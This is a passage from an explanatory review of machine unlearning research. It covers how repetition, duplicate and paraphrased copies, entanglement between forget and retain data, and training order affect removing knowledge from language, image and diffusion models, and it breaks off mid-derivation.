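Krishnan and colleagues then studied OLMo-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model whose training corpus is public. They collected questions about capital cities, book authors, and assorted facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, they counted how often its two parts, such as "France" and "Paris", occurred within 200 tokens of each other in the main training corpus. They used these counts to split each collection into rare, middle, and frequent groups. They then trained the model to unlearn either the rare group or the frequent one, while training it on the middle group to preserve other knowledge.

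| Median count in the training corpus | Rare group | Middle group | Frequent group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 4,897 | 202,202 | 1,749,344 |
| Wikipedia facts | 226 | 1,940 | 185,913 |
| Book authors | 124 | 7,436 | 21,362 |

"Rare" and "frequent" are relative to each collection. Aruba and its capital, Oranjestad, count as a rare pair with 44,341 occurrences, about twice the median for frequent pairs of books and authors. None of the collections focuses on facts that appear only once or twice in the training data, as may be typical of a private person's details.

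After unlearning, Krishnan and colleagues asked the model reworded versions of the questions. They also showed it each question with the correct answer and compared the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False". When general performance had dropped by a similar amount, accuracy on the reworded questions usually fell less for frequent facts than for rare ones. Where accuracy on frequent facts did fall as far, their true-or-false score stayed above 99% of its starting value, so the model could no longer produce the answer but still classified it as correct. A general bias towards "True" would inflate that score, since every answer shown was correct, but it would also have inflated the scores for rare facts, which fell further.

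The pattern was least consistent for books. Krishnan and colleagues report that rare authors were easier to remove than frequent ones with gradient ascent on the reworded questions, and with refusal training on the true-or-false test. Books also had the smallest ratio between the median counts of the frequent and rare groups, about 170 to 1, compared with about 360 to 1 for capitals and 820 to 1 for the Wikipedia facts. A weaker effect where the frequency gap is smaller would fit the frequency explanation, but three collections are too few to establish it.

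The "I don't know" exception did not hold for OLMo-7B. Refusal training removed rare capitals and rare Wikipedia facts faster than frequent ones on both tests. One possible reason is that OLMo-7B's web training text probably contained "I don't know" many times. Another is that both of its tests use questions, the format that refusal training changes. Neither test resembles the biography test, in which the small models kept nearly everything.

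Counting pairs of words is a crude way to measure how often a corpus states a fact. The rare group of books includes *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice*, with a count of 128 for that title near Shakespeare's name, but the corpus must link Shakespeare to the short title, *Othello*, far more often. Errors like this make the groups less distinct, so they are more likely to hide a frequency effect than to create one. Other studies use fame as a stand-in for frequency. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses popularity labels based on Wikipedia links and ratings by language models.

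Famous facts are connected to more of what a model has learned, which makes the effect of repetition hard to isolate. For example, much of what a model learns about French history, tourism and football depends on the association between Paris and France. Frequent facts may resist removal because of such connections rather than repetition itself. The biography experiment avoids this problem because everyone in it was invented, and the people whose biographies were repeated most had no more connections than the others. It is therefore better evidence that repetition matters, even though its models were tiny.

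Unlearning doesn't fully remove rare knowledge either. *ShadowBench* (2026) tested a version of NPO on popular and obscure entities from technology, sports and entertainment. The rate at which the model wrote out the supposedly forgotten name in its reasoning was above 74% for popular entities and zero for obscure ones. But for obscure entities, the benchmark's "shadow accuracy", which reflects associations that survive without the name, was still 60% to 90%.

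### Identical text repeated a hundred times

In their translation experiment, Baluta and colleagues repeated the text word for word, up to a hundred times. The more often a set of sentences occurred, the higher its exposure before unlearning. To check that the repetition caused this, they trained a second model with the frequencies swapped between sets, so that the sentences that occurred a hundred times in the first model's training data, for example, occurred only once in the second's. Exposure again rose with the number of copies.

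So repetition put the model further from the target, as the frequency explanation predicts, but it didn't clearly make removal more damaging. Baluta and colleagues found a slightly better trade-off for sentences that were both surprising and repeated, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. But their explanation, that gradient ascent didn't overshoot on these sentences, could apply to repetition alone.

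Suppose that one pass of gradient ascent on any set of sentences lowers their exposure by 3 and the model's translation quality by two points (these figures are invented). Sentences seen once might start at an exposure of 1 and end at −2, below the target of zero, while sentences seen a hundred times might start at 3 and end on the target. The repeated sentences end closer to the target, although the damage to translation quality is the same. Stopping after a third of a pass on the sentences seen once would have brought them to zero with less damage than a full pass on the repeated ones. Baluta and colleagues suggest that stopping early could help with ordinary sentences.

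The two studies also differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Krishnan and colleagues | Baluta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 models and OLMo-7B | A 220-million-parameter translation model |
| What repeats | A fact, mostly in varied wording | A sentence or random string, word for word |
| What unlearning trains on | Questions about the fact | The repeated text itself |
| Method | Gradient ascent, SimNPO or "I don't know", all with retained data | Gradient ascent without retained data |
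| Length of unlearning | 20 passes for the GPT-2 models | One pass of 16 steps |
| Main measure | Recall that survives, including in another format | Match to a reference model, set against translation quality |

The results are compatible because a sentence seen a hundred times can need more unlearning than a sentence seen once, yet the model can still forget a lot relative to the damage done. Baluta and colleagues didn't test whether a different kind of prompt could still draw out a repeated sentence, which is where the biography groups differed. In the biography experiment, training on retained questions protected some of the model's other abilities, so damage from a longer removal would not show up in the same way as in the translation model.

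Repetition therefore means there is more to remove, and probably that more survives a removal that looks complete. It is still unclear whether repetition also increases collateral damage, because neither study unlearned identical text that had been repeated different numbers of times in training, stopped each run at its own target, and then compared the damage.

### A passage with two copies

In those experiments the unlearning methods went after a whole repeated text or fact. An actual deletion request may cover only some of the copies, and the memorization score is then a poor guide. Suppose two documents in a training set contain the same line, giving Maria Ortiz's phone number. Let r_k be the chance that a model trained on k copies completes the number correctly, and suppose that r_0 = 0, r_1 = 0.93 and r_2 = 0.96. The memorization score leaves out one example at a time, so each copy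 gets

$$r_2-r_1=0.96-0.93=0.03$$

By this score the model has barely memorized either copy, yet it recites the number 96% of the time. Leaving out both copies gives a very different figure:

$$r_2-r_0=0.96-0=0.96$$

With k copies, the effect of all of them together is the sum of the steps from each count to the next:

$$r_k-r_0=\sum_{j=1}^{k}(r_j-r_{j-1})$$

The leave-one-out score is only the last term in this sum. It is close to zero when one more copy makes no difference, either because the model has hardly learned the text or because it has already seen more copies than it needs. If a model needs dozens of exposures before it can recite a line, the puzzle arises between the 99th and 100th copies instead of between the first and second.

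Baluta and colleagues avoid the problem because their reference model was trained on none of the copies. Their memorization measure therefore corresponds to r_k − r_0, which can keep rising with repetition while the leave-one-out score falls.

Whether Maria's number is hard to remove depends on whether the forget set contains one or both of the documents. If it contains only one, the retrained model still recites the number 93% of the time. The original model is already within three points of that, so unlearning has almost nothing to change. If it contains both, the retrained model can't produce the number, and unlearning has to close the whole 96-point gap.

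Methods that sort examples by memorization score can therefore fail on duplicates. RUM would put both copies in the low-memorization group, which its best combination for CIFAR-10 left alone. If the same rule were applied to Maria's two documents, the model would still output her number, even though the request covered every copy. A developer could avoid this by grouping the copies first and scoring each group as a unit.

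Unlearning can also remove too much. Identical copies of a text always have the same loss under a given model, so gradient ascent on one copy makes the other equally unlikely. If only one document is in the forget set, gradient ascent can easily push the chance of reciting the number far below the retrained model's 93%. That counts as over-forgetting under the formal definition, although Maria would probably prefer it.

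Adding a retain loss creates a direct conflict, because the method raises the loss on the forgotten copy and lowers it on the identical retained one. The conflict matters more when retained copies are sampled more often. With 50,000 retained examples and batches of 32, a single copy appears about once every 1,560 steps, so a short unlearning run may never sample it. If 1% of the retained examples repeat the forgotten line, one appears about every three steps, and training on it counteracts the unlearning.

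That conflict can't explain Krishnan and colleagues' result. Their retained questions were about other people or other facts, so the model's remaining recall of the biographies must have come from what it learned before unlearning began.

### Near-duplicates and paraphrases

Exact copies are the simplest case of repetition. Suppose the second document gives Maria's number in a different sentence. A model retrained without the first document might no longer reproduce its wording, but it would still have learned the number from the second. When the request is to remove a private fact, every paraphrase that states the fact counts as a copy. When the request is to remove exact wording, such as a song lyric, a long quotation inside another document matters much more than a paraphrase.

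Similarly, if a person has ten biographies in the training data, each one would have a memorization score near zero, but the ten together would have a high score.

Finding every copy of a text in a large corpus is itself a research problem. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, traced the words of *Never Gonna Give You Up* through the text used in a late stage of one model family's training. Five-word sequences found in this corpus cover 94.2% of the song, and 25-word sequences cover 56.4%. The matches came from at least 147 documents. Elsewhere, they found the lyrics in a Python file, a sandwich review and a news report about a flash mob.

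Some matching text predates the work. About a fifth of *Red Terror*, a song by The Weeknd, overlaps in seven-word sequences with a corpus compiled before the song's release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. Exact matching also misses translations, paraphrases and text with different formatting. Jha and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models can complete a passage word for word even after researchers remove every exact match from the training data.

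Copies of a text left out of the forget set can prevent its removal, but approximate methods may not need every copy to suppress the text. Jha and colleagues tried to make six language models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, stop reproducing 50 songs and books. They counted the short passages that each model could still complete with a probability of at least one in a thousand.

When Jha and colleagues built the forget set by searching the training corpora for matching text, SimNPO reduced the number of these passages by about 21% on average. When they used passages from the works themselves, the reduction was 99.4%, even though the forget set didn't include the copies scattered through other documents. The two kinds of forget set also differed in size, and so in the number of unlearning steps, but the second result still supports the point about Maria's number, that training against a text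 suppresses it wherever it came from. Using the works' own passages also made the models lose 86.3% of the passages they could complete from works that nobody had asked to remove. Jha and colleagues suggest this may be because different works share phrases and sources.

Missing copies don't fully explain the weak result from searching, either. On three of the models, Jha and colleagues ran other unlearning methods on the same search-built forget sets. With one type of search, SimNPO cut the number of passages by 10.5%, while UNDIAL, which trains the model on an adjusted version of its own predictions, cut it by 98.2%. But UNDIAL also removed 83.5% of the passages from the works to be kept.

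## What happens when the data to remove resembles the data to keep?

Suppose a user asks to have one photograph of a tabby cat removed, and the training set also holds a nearly identical photograph that must stay. An image classifier converts each photograph into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and then scores each class by a weighted sum of those numbers. The two photographs have almost the same embedding, so any change to the weights that alters the scores of one also alters those of the other.

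In an invented example, both photographs start with a score of 4 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". A relabelling method trains the model to call the first one a dog until its cat score has fallen by 3 and its dog score has risen by 3. If the two embeddings are equally long and have a similarity of 0.9 (1 would mean that they point in the same direction), the second photograph's scores move 0.9 times as far, to 1.3 for "cat" and 2.7 for "dog". The model now mislabels a photograph whose label it should have kept. For a photograph of a truck with a similarity of 0.1, the cat and dog scores move by only 0.3. A model retrained without the first photograph would still label both tabbies as cats.

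This arithmetic assumes that only the last layer changes, but unlearning usually changes earlier layers too. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) proves a similar result for gradient ascent on a single example in linear regression. The extra squared error on a retained example, compared with retraining, grows with the square of its similarity to the removed example, apart from a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. A retained example with a similarity of 0.9 therefore gets about nine times as much extra error as one with a similarity of 0.3.

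Training on the retained photograph at the same time should move the model's prediction for it back towards "cat". Dolgova and Stich show, for random labels in a simple classifier, that training on all the retained data corrects the model's predictions on that data, but doesn't generally correct its predictions on new images that resemble the removed ones.

### A score for whole forget sets

Zhao and colleagues measure entanglement, the degree to which forget and retain data share internal representations, with a single score for the whole forget set. Write φ for an image's embedding in the original model, R for the retain set and S for the forget set. The averages of the embeddings are μ_R for the retain set, μ_S for the forget set and μ for all the training data. Then

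$$\text{ES}=\frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\lVert\phi_i-\mu_R\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\lVert\phi_j-\mu_S\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\mu_R-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_S-\mu\rVert^2\right)}$$

The score divides the spread within the two sets by a measure of the distance between their centres. It is high when both sets are spread out and their centres nearly coincide.

Zhao and colleagues created forget sets with different entanglement scores by sorting the training images by distance from the overall centre μ and taking 3,000 at a time from different parts of the list. The images farthest from the centre formed the low-entanglement set. On CIFAR-10, the three sets had scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612.

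These labels are relative. If the forget and retain sets are equally spread out, a score of 310 means that the distance between their centres is only about an eighth of the distance from a typical image to the centre of its own set. At a score of 1,612, it is about a nineteenth.

| ToW on CIFAR-10 | Low (310) | Medium (1,077) | High (1,612) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.759 |
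| Fine-tuning | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.908 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.941 | 0.920 | 0.800 |
| SCRUB | 0.944 | 0.939 | 0.920 |
| SalUn | 0.783 | 0.656 | 0.618 |
| Random-label | 0.767 | 0.663 | 0.443 |

All eight methods that Zhao and colleagues tried did worse as the score rose. The same order held on CIFAR-100 and for two networks trained on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. On CIFAR-10, the two relabelling methods did worst at every level. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is the tabby problem, in which forcing a wrong label onto a forgotten image also forces it onto the image's retained neighbours and so lowers accuracy on the retain set.

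The detailed accuracies support this explanation for Random-label but not for SalUn. On the high-entanglement set, SalUn still classified 99.97% of the retained images correctly. It scored badly because it forgot too much, classifying only 40.7% of the forget set correctly, compared with 77.3% for the retrained model. Its accuracy on retained images was lowest, at 91.4%, on the set with the least entanglement. Random-label's accuracy on retained images fell from 95.4% to 91.9% as entanglement increased, but over-forgetting lowered its ToW, too, more than the loss of accuracy on retained images did.

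The experiment also has a design weakness, because each level of entanglement uses different images. The retrained model correctly classified 95.1% of the low-entanglement images and 94.1% of the medium ones, but only 77.3% of the high ones. The high-entanglement set therefore required a larger change, regardless of its effect on neighbours. In the top row of the table, the untouched model's ToW is 0.185 lower on the high set than on the low one, and Random-label was the only method whose ToW fell by more than that. The results are consistent with entanglement making removal harder, but much of the decline could come from the images themselves.

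### Damage to the nearest examples

Dolgova and Stich compared their results with a retrained model's image by image, instead of scoring a whole set. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, deleted half of the couch images, and examined what happened to the couch images that were meant to stay.

| Accuracy (%) | All retained images | Retained couches | Removed couches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 |
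| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 |
| Random labels | 94.6 | 88.2 | 73.2 |
| SalUn | 94.3 | 81.2 | 67.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 94.1 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Local teacher | 99.4 | 97.4 | 53.4 |

Gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 1.3 points across the retain set and by 33 points on the retained couches. It left the model about equally accurate on the couches to keep and the couches to remove, whereas the retrained model's accuracy on the two groups differs by 52 points. The method therefore removed too little and also damaged performance on the couches to keep. Running it for longer would probably lower accuracy on both groups.

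SalUn changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set, but the score on the retained couches still fell by 18.5 points. This is likely because weights important to the forget set can be just as important to similar retained examples (*Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, 2026).

The local teacher in the last row is Dolgova and Stich's own method. They train a small network on the retained images closest to the forget set, then train the original model on the retain set as usual and on the removed couches with the small network's predictions as targets. A retrained model would also classify a removed couch largely by what it had learned from similar images, so these targets are closer to the right answer than random labels are. Using similar images mattered, because a teacher trained on randomly chosen retained images classified only 0.3% of the removed couches correctly, and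 unlearning with its predictions pushed accuracy on them down to 20%, far below the target. Some of the damage that researchers attribute to entanglement therefore comes from training the model towards the wrong answers on the forgotten examples.

In language models, too, unlearning does the most damage close to the forget set. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, measured each retained example's distance from the forget set in the model's internal representations, and found that answers to the closest examples changed most after unlearning. They then sampled the closest retained examples more often during unlearning. This raised the score for nearby knowledge from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, while the score for forgetting barely changed.

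Baluta and colleagues suggest that unlearning may affect similar examples more if the model has memorized them. In their translation experiment, they ran gradient ascent on sentences that had occurred a hundred times in training. The model also began to forget similar sentences that had occurred once, but its performance on similar sentences from outside the training data hardly changed.

Text can also resemble other text in subject or in form. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) uses the example of forgetting that the historian Benedetto Varchi was born in Florence. Other facts about Florence and facts about other Italian humanists, such as Petrarch, are close in subject. A question about someone else's birthplace may be similar only in form, and the paper cites earlier work in which performance dropped most on questions of the same form. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) includes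 such look-alikes in its test of forgetting the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres. The paper found significant over-forgetting that a simpler evaluation had missed, using these look-alikes and questions on topics ranging from near to distant.

### The same text, separated to different degrees

None of these experiments varied entanglement while keeping the data the same. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, did so by varying how they trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same English Wikipedia text. The forget set was every article on biology, about 3.7% of the text. They set aside medicine, chemistry and earth science as adjacent topics and treated everything else as retained data.

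To separate biology from the rest, Wybitul and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer for it. During the separating phase, biology articles could change only this reserved part. For a random tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off, so the model had to learn to do without it. The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual. They applied this phase to the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training to compare six levels of separation.

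All three measures used to check the result, including Zhao and colleagues' entanglement score, showed biology moving away from the other topics as the separating phase grew longer. The largest jump came between 40% and 60%.

They then applied three unlearning methods to every model, without using information about the reserved parts. To make the comparison fair, they measured how much the loss on retained text had risen by the time the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, a rise that multiplies perplexity by about 1.5.

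- Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology, mainly on words the model predicts confidently, while training on retained text. The most separated models paid about a quarter of the retained loss that the most entangled one did.
- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's internal activations on biology text in random directions and holds those on retained text in place. The cost was again about a quarter, although all of RMU's costs were tiny. The model with 20% separation was an exception, doing about as well as the most separated ones.
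- Weight divergence regularization trains on retained text while pushing the weights away from their original values. The most entangled model's cost was only about 1.3 times that of the most separated ones, and the margins of error overlapped.

The loss for weight divergence contains no biology text, so the method has less opportunity to use the separation. This may explain its weaker result.

The adjacent topics are a harder test because they lie closest to biology and no method trained on them. Weighted gradient ascent again lowered the performance of the most entangled model about four times as much. The losses followed the same order under weight divergence, but with overlapping errors, and followed no clear order under RMU.

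This is the best evidence that entanglement itself causes collateral damage, since neither the data nor the unlearning method changed between models. Wybitul and colleagues caution that the altered training may have changed other properties of the model besides entanglement. One candidate is location, because the technique was originally designed to concentrate a topic in a chosen group of parameters. Biology may be easier to remove because it is stored in fewer parameters, not because its representations overlap less with others. The researchers also trained only one model at each level, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the irregularities, such as the 20% model under RMU.

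The experiment removed an entire field of knowledge. A single article about frogs would have much in common with the biology articles that had to stay, and separating biology from the rest of Wikipedia wouldn't help separate the frog article from them.

### Horses, donkeys and castles

Image generators offer another test, because researchers can see whether removing one concept damages related ones. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, from drawing particular concepts, such as "horse". They aimed to remove the concept rather than the influence of particular training images, so they had no retrained model for comparison.

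Researchers defined entanglement as the share of a concept's region of internal activations that overlaps with the regions of other concepts. To estimate it, they recorded activations for many prompts about a concept and counted how many fell within a set distance of an activation for a neighbouring concept. "Dog" overlaps heavily with "puppy" and "labrador", much more than "castle" does with "fortress" and "palace".

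STEREO, one of the most aggressive of the thirteen methods tested, damaged neighbouring concepts more as the overlap rose. In the table, a score of 100 means the model draws the neighbours as reliably as it did before the removal.

| Removed concept | Estimated overlap | Neighbours preserved under STEREO |
|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8 |
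| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8 |

Preservation fell with each increase in overlap, but there are only five concepts, and four are animals with similar overlap. Wang and colleagues therefore added snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car, and ran four methods on them. Average preservation again fell steadily as overlap rose, but only from 65.0 to 58.8. It also tended to fall for each method separately, with correlations between −0.2 and −0.7. Overlap probably matters most for methods that erase aggressively.

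A concept's overlap also depends on the model. The estimate for "castle" was 0.27 in the original Stable Diffusion model but 0.72 in SDXL, a later version. When one milder method was tested on three concepts in SDXL, preservation fell as overlap rose, from 90.9 for cat (overlap 0.65) to 85.0 for castle (0.72) and 77.1 for dog (0.92). Estimates also vary within a model. In the original, the estimate for "castle" rose to 0.77 when Wang and colleagues measured it at an earlier step of image generation. The ranking of concepts stayed much the same, so it is more trustworthy than any single value.

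Wang and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much unlearning must disturb other concepts:

$$\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

Here κ is the overlap, ε is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the removed concept, and γ is the average distance that activations move on prompts about other things. L limits how quickly an image's content can change as activations move. At equal ε and L, removing "dog" should move these activations at least 3.3 times as far as removing "castle", because their overlaps are 0.89 and 0.27. When STEREO removed each concept, the activations of neighbouring concepts moved 3.4 times as far for "dog" as for "castle".

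The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it limits how much activations move, not how much harm results. A model retrained without any pictures of horses would also have different activations for donkeys, but it might still draw donkeys well. L is only an upper limit on how much an image can change for a given movement, so it doesn't show that the image must change. The proof also assumes that an overlap covering, say, 80% of the "horse" region affects at least 80% of prompts about everything else. This is hard to accept when the overlap is almost entirely with ponies and donkeys and not at all with teapots.

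The experiments still show a trade-off between removing a concept and preserving its neighbours. None of the thirteen methods removed the concept from more than 90% of images whose prompts named it while keeping a preservation score above 80. TRUST, which changes only neurons associated with the target concept, came closest, with 94.2% removal and a preservation score of 76.4. Methods that preserved neighbouring concepts better tended to leave the model able to generate the target from indirect prompts. For example, a prompt about a jockey at a racetrack could still produce a horse.

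Restoring a model's accuracy on retained examples that resemble the forgotten ones can undo the removal. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) first raised the loss on a forget set, then retrained the model on closely related retained images, using a standard technique to hold the forget set's average loss steady. The loss fell on forgotten images that resembled the retained ones and rose on the others, so accuracy on the forget set climbed even though the average stayed steady. They reduced this effect by holding the whole distribution of losses in place instead of the average.

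Keeping related facts fully intact can undermine the removal of a fact, because the model may infer the removed fact from them. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) tested whether related facts that remained in the model supported the removed one. Taking them into account lowered the measured effectiveness of unlearning by at least 20% in most cases, and by more than 30% in over half.

### How entanglement relates to memorization

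Odd photographs have fewer near neighbours than ordinary ones and higher memorization scores, so one would expect memorization to fall as entanglement rises. Baluta and colleagues' random strings fit this expectation, as they were slow to remove but removing them did little damage.

In Zhao and colleagues' three CIFAR-10 sets, the average memorization score rose with entanglement, from 0.084 to 0.134 to 0.390. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 0.159 to 0.222 to 0.317. Each set contained images with memorization scores across the whole range from 0 to 1. When the researchers instead grouped images by memorization, entanglement was high in every group.

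| Entanglement score | Low memorization | Medium memorization | High memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21,134 | 32,786 | 14,737 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30,029 | 58,683 | 20,529 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that entanglement and memorization are distinct properties. A high entanglement score also doesn't guarantee that a set is hard to remove. All three CIFAR-10 values are at least nine times the "high-entanglement" set's 1,612, yet the low-memorization group needed almost no unlearning.

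This is because the score compares the centres of two sets and ignores which images lie next to each other. If a forget set contains images from every class, its centre will lie close to the centre of the whole dataset, even if each image in it is unusual and has no near neighbours. By the formula, 3,000 CIFAR-10 images drawn at random should score roughly 13,000, so the three memorization groups are at least as well mixed with the retained data as a random sample.

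The score can also mislead in the other direction. Zhao and colleagues built their low-entanglement set from the images farthest from the overall centre. A clear photograph of a cat may be far from that centre but still sit in a dense cluster of similar photographs, where the tabby problem should be worst. Images near the overall centre may be ones the network can't classify confidently, which would explain why they are more memorized on average. Dolgova and Stich's measure, the similarity between each retained image and the forget set, is better suited to finding the neighbours at risk.

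An example can also be both memorized and surrounded by neighbours without being hard to remove. Suppose an image of a truck is mislabelled "cat", but its embedding is still close to those of correctly labelled trucks. A model retrained without it would probably classify it as a truck, so removing it correctly moves the model's prediction towards the label its neighbours already have, and any effect on them should be harmless. Trying to remove it by assigning a random label, such as "frog", would pull those neighbours towards a wrong answer.

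## Does it matter when the model saw the example?

A language model usually trains on each document only once or a few times. After a document near the start of training, the model may train on billions more words. Every later update changes the weights slightly, so ordinary training could gradually erase some of what the model learned from that document and leave less to remove.

### Forgetting without any unlearning

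Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, tested whether this happens. They count an example as forgotten if, k training steps after the model last saw it, a particular privacy attack succeeds no more often than a chosen rate. If the attack is membership inference and the rate is 50%, an example is forgotten when the attacker does no better than chance.

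They planted examples that a model could learn only by memorizing, such as random strings, then continued training on other data and ran the attack at intervals. For speech and language models, they measured exposure, which compares the planted secret with all the secrets it could have been:

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2(\text{number of possible secrets})-\log_2(\text{rank of the planted secret})$$

Candidate secrets are ranked by loss, and the one with the lowest loss has rank 1. At an exposure of 14, the planted secret is in the top 1/16,000 of the list, and each one-point drop in exposure doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs.

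In a speech-recognition model that had seen its planted phrases 20 times, exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 over the next 10,000 steps, which made the phrases about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, exposure was about 2, slightly above the level for phrases the model had never seen. In a 110-million-parameter language model, exposure fell back to the level of random guessing within 10,000 steps, but it had peaked at only about 2. An image classifier forgot more slowly. After a single update on ten copies of each planted image, the attack's precision took ten more passes through the data, or about 50,000 steps, to fall to roughly 65%.

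Repeated and atypical examples faded more slowly. So did examples the image classifier saw just before a scheduled tenfold cut in the learning rate, because later updates were too small to undo much. How much a model forgets therefore depends on the size of later updates as well as their number.

This kind of forgetting is a weaker guarantee than unlearning, because it covers only the attacks that researchers have tried. Jagielski and colleagues also describe an attacker who knows the whole training set and the batch order, and so can replay training with and without an example and check which result matches the model. On a small model, this attack was still 97% accurate 95 passes after the example appeared. Ordinary attackers lack that knowledge, and the random order of later data hides the example from them. For a simple model that estimates an average, Jagielski and colleagues prove that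 an upper bound on the remaining trace shrinks in proportion to 1/k.

*Hubble* has since tested timing during pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. The researchers trained six one-billion-parameter models, each of which saw the test passages during a different quarter or half of training. The model that saw the passages only in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end. The one that saw them only in the last quarter memorized more than a model that saw them throughout. *Hubble* therefore advises developers to put sensitive text early in training.

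A model can retain some record of the order in which it saw its training material. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned in six stages. When researchers averaged its internal activations for the material from each stage, the six averages lay along a straight line in the order of training. This doesn't show that a model keeps the content of early pretraining text.

### One dataset in four positions

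If early examples fade, the most recent ones should have the most left to remove. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of order in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. They fine-tuned each of five Llama and Qwen language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the same four datasets. One dataset was the forget set, which they placed first, second, third or last. The other three, which included the TOFU biographies and a set of school maths problems, stayed in the same order.

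They then ran one pass of unlearning on every model, using gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO without retained data. The forget score is the drop in the average log-probability of the response to be unlearned and 20 rewordings of it, so a low score means slow forgetting. These are the scores for gradient ascent.

| Model | Forget set first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
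| Llama, 8 billion | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| Llama, 13 billion | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |

Every model forgot most slowly when the forget set came last, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. (The 13- and 14-billion-parameter models had a lower learning rate during unlearning, so their scores aren't comparable with the other models' scores.) The negative score means the responses became more likely on average, perhaps because probability moved from the target wording to the rewordings.

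Yu and colleagues report one exception among the 15 combinations of model and method, the small Qwen model with SimNPO. Their scores show another exception, the large Qwen model with SimNPO, where the score was 0.24 when the forget set came first, 0.64 when it came second and 0.99 when it came last.

The evidence suggests that the last dataset is slow to unlearn, but it doesn't support a general rule that older data is easier to remove. Passive forgetting would predict a gradual trend, with the oldest data the easiest to remove, and the scores don't show one. In 7 of the 15 combinations, forgetting was fastest when the forget set came third, so a single later stage was enough to remove that slowness. In the large Qwen model, the dataset that came first was much slower to unlearn than the one that came third.

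One likely reason is that a model is most confident about what it has just learned. When a model assigns a response probability p, the gradient ascent update to its scores is roughly proportional to 1 − p, so a response at 0.60 gets an update about 40 times as large as one at 0.99. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Yu and colleagues found pairs of Llama models that started with nearly identical predictions and still diverged during unlearning.

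The learning-rate schedule could also contribute. Each stage in the main experiments held the rate steady and then lowered it over the last 2% of steps, which lets a model fit the current data closely. If the forget set comes last, unlearning starts from that close fit. Otherwise, later stages have already moved the weights away from it. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment on the small Qwen model with a schedule that lowers the rate gradually, and the recency effect remained. They conclude that the schedule can't explain the dependence on order, but both schedules end with a low rate, which they acknowledge may over-train a model on its last dataset. A run with a constant rate would separate the effect of order from the effect of the low final rate.

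Other checks gave mixed support for the recency effect. It appeared in the small Qwen model at every learning rate tested, but in a Llama model only at the larger rates. Repeat runs of the small Qwen model with four random seeds agreed closely for the first few steps and then spread out.

Slow forgetting doesn't necessarily mean more collateral damage. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent changed the answers to TOFU questions least when the forget set came last, so unlearning may have had less effect on everything. In the small Qwen model, by contrast, gradient ascent removed the least when the forget set came last but cut maths accuracy by 55 percentage points, compared with at most 18 for the other positions.

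Training order also affected whether forgetting one wording of an answer extended to another. Yu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on 40 prompts, each with three responses, two of which were different wordings of the same answer. They taught the three sets of responses in all six possible orders, then used gradient ascent to make one of the two wordings unlikely. The other wording became unlikely too in only the two models that had learned the targeted wording first; the other four models kept it. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from a single small model and 40 prompts, but it fits the idea that later training changes how a model stores what it learned earlier.

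### Why two histories can't share one result

Yu and colleagues also prove that training order can make it impossible for a forget-only method to match the retrained model. Their proof is for linear regression with more weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the data equally well, and training order influences which one the model reaches.

Take two models, one trained on dataset A and then B, the other on B and then A. Suppose that the forget set is a single example with input x, of length 1, and recorded value y. A model with weights θ predicts x·θ. One step of gradient ascent on the squared error, with step size η, changes the weights to

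$$\theta+2\eta\,(x\cdot\theta-y)\,x$$

Applying the same step to both models and subtracting one result from the other cancels y. If Δ₀ is the difference between the two models' weights before unlearning and Δ_t is the difference after t steps, then

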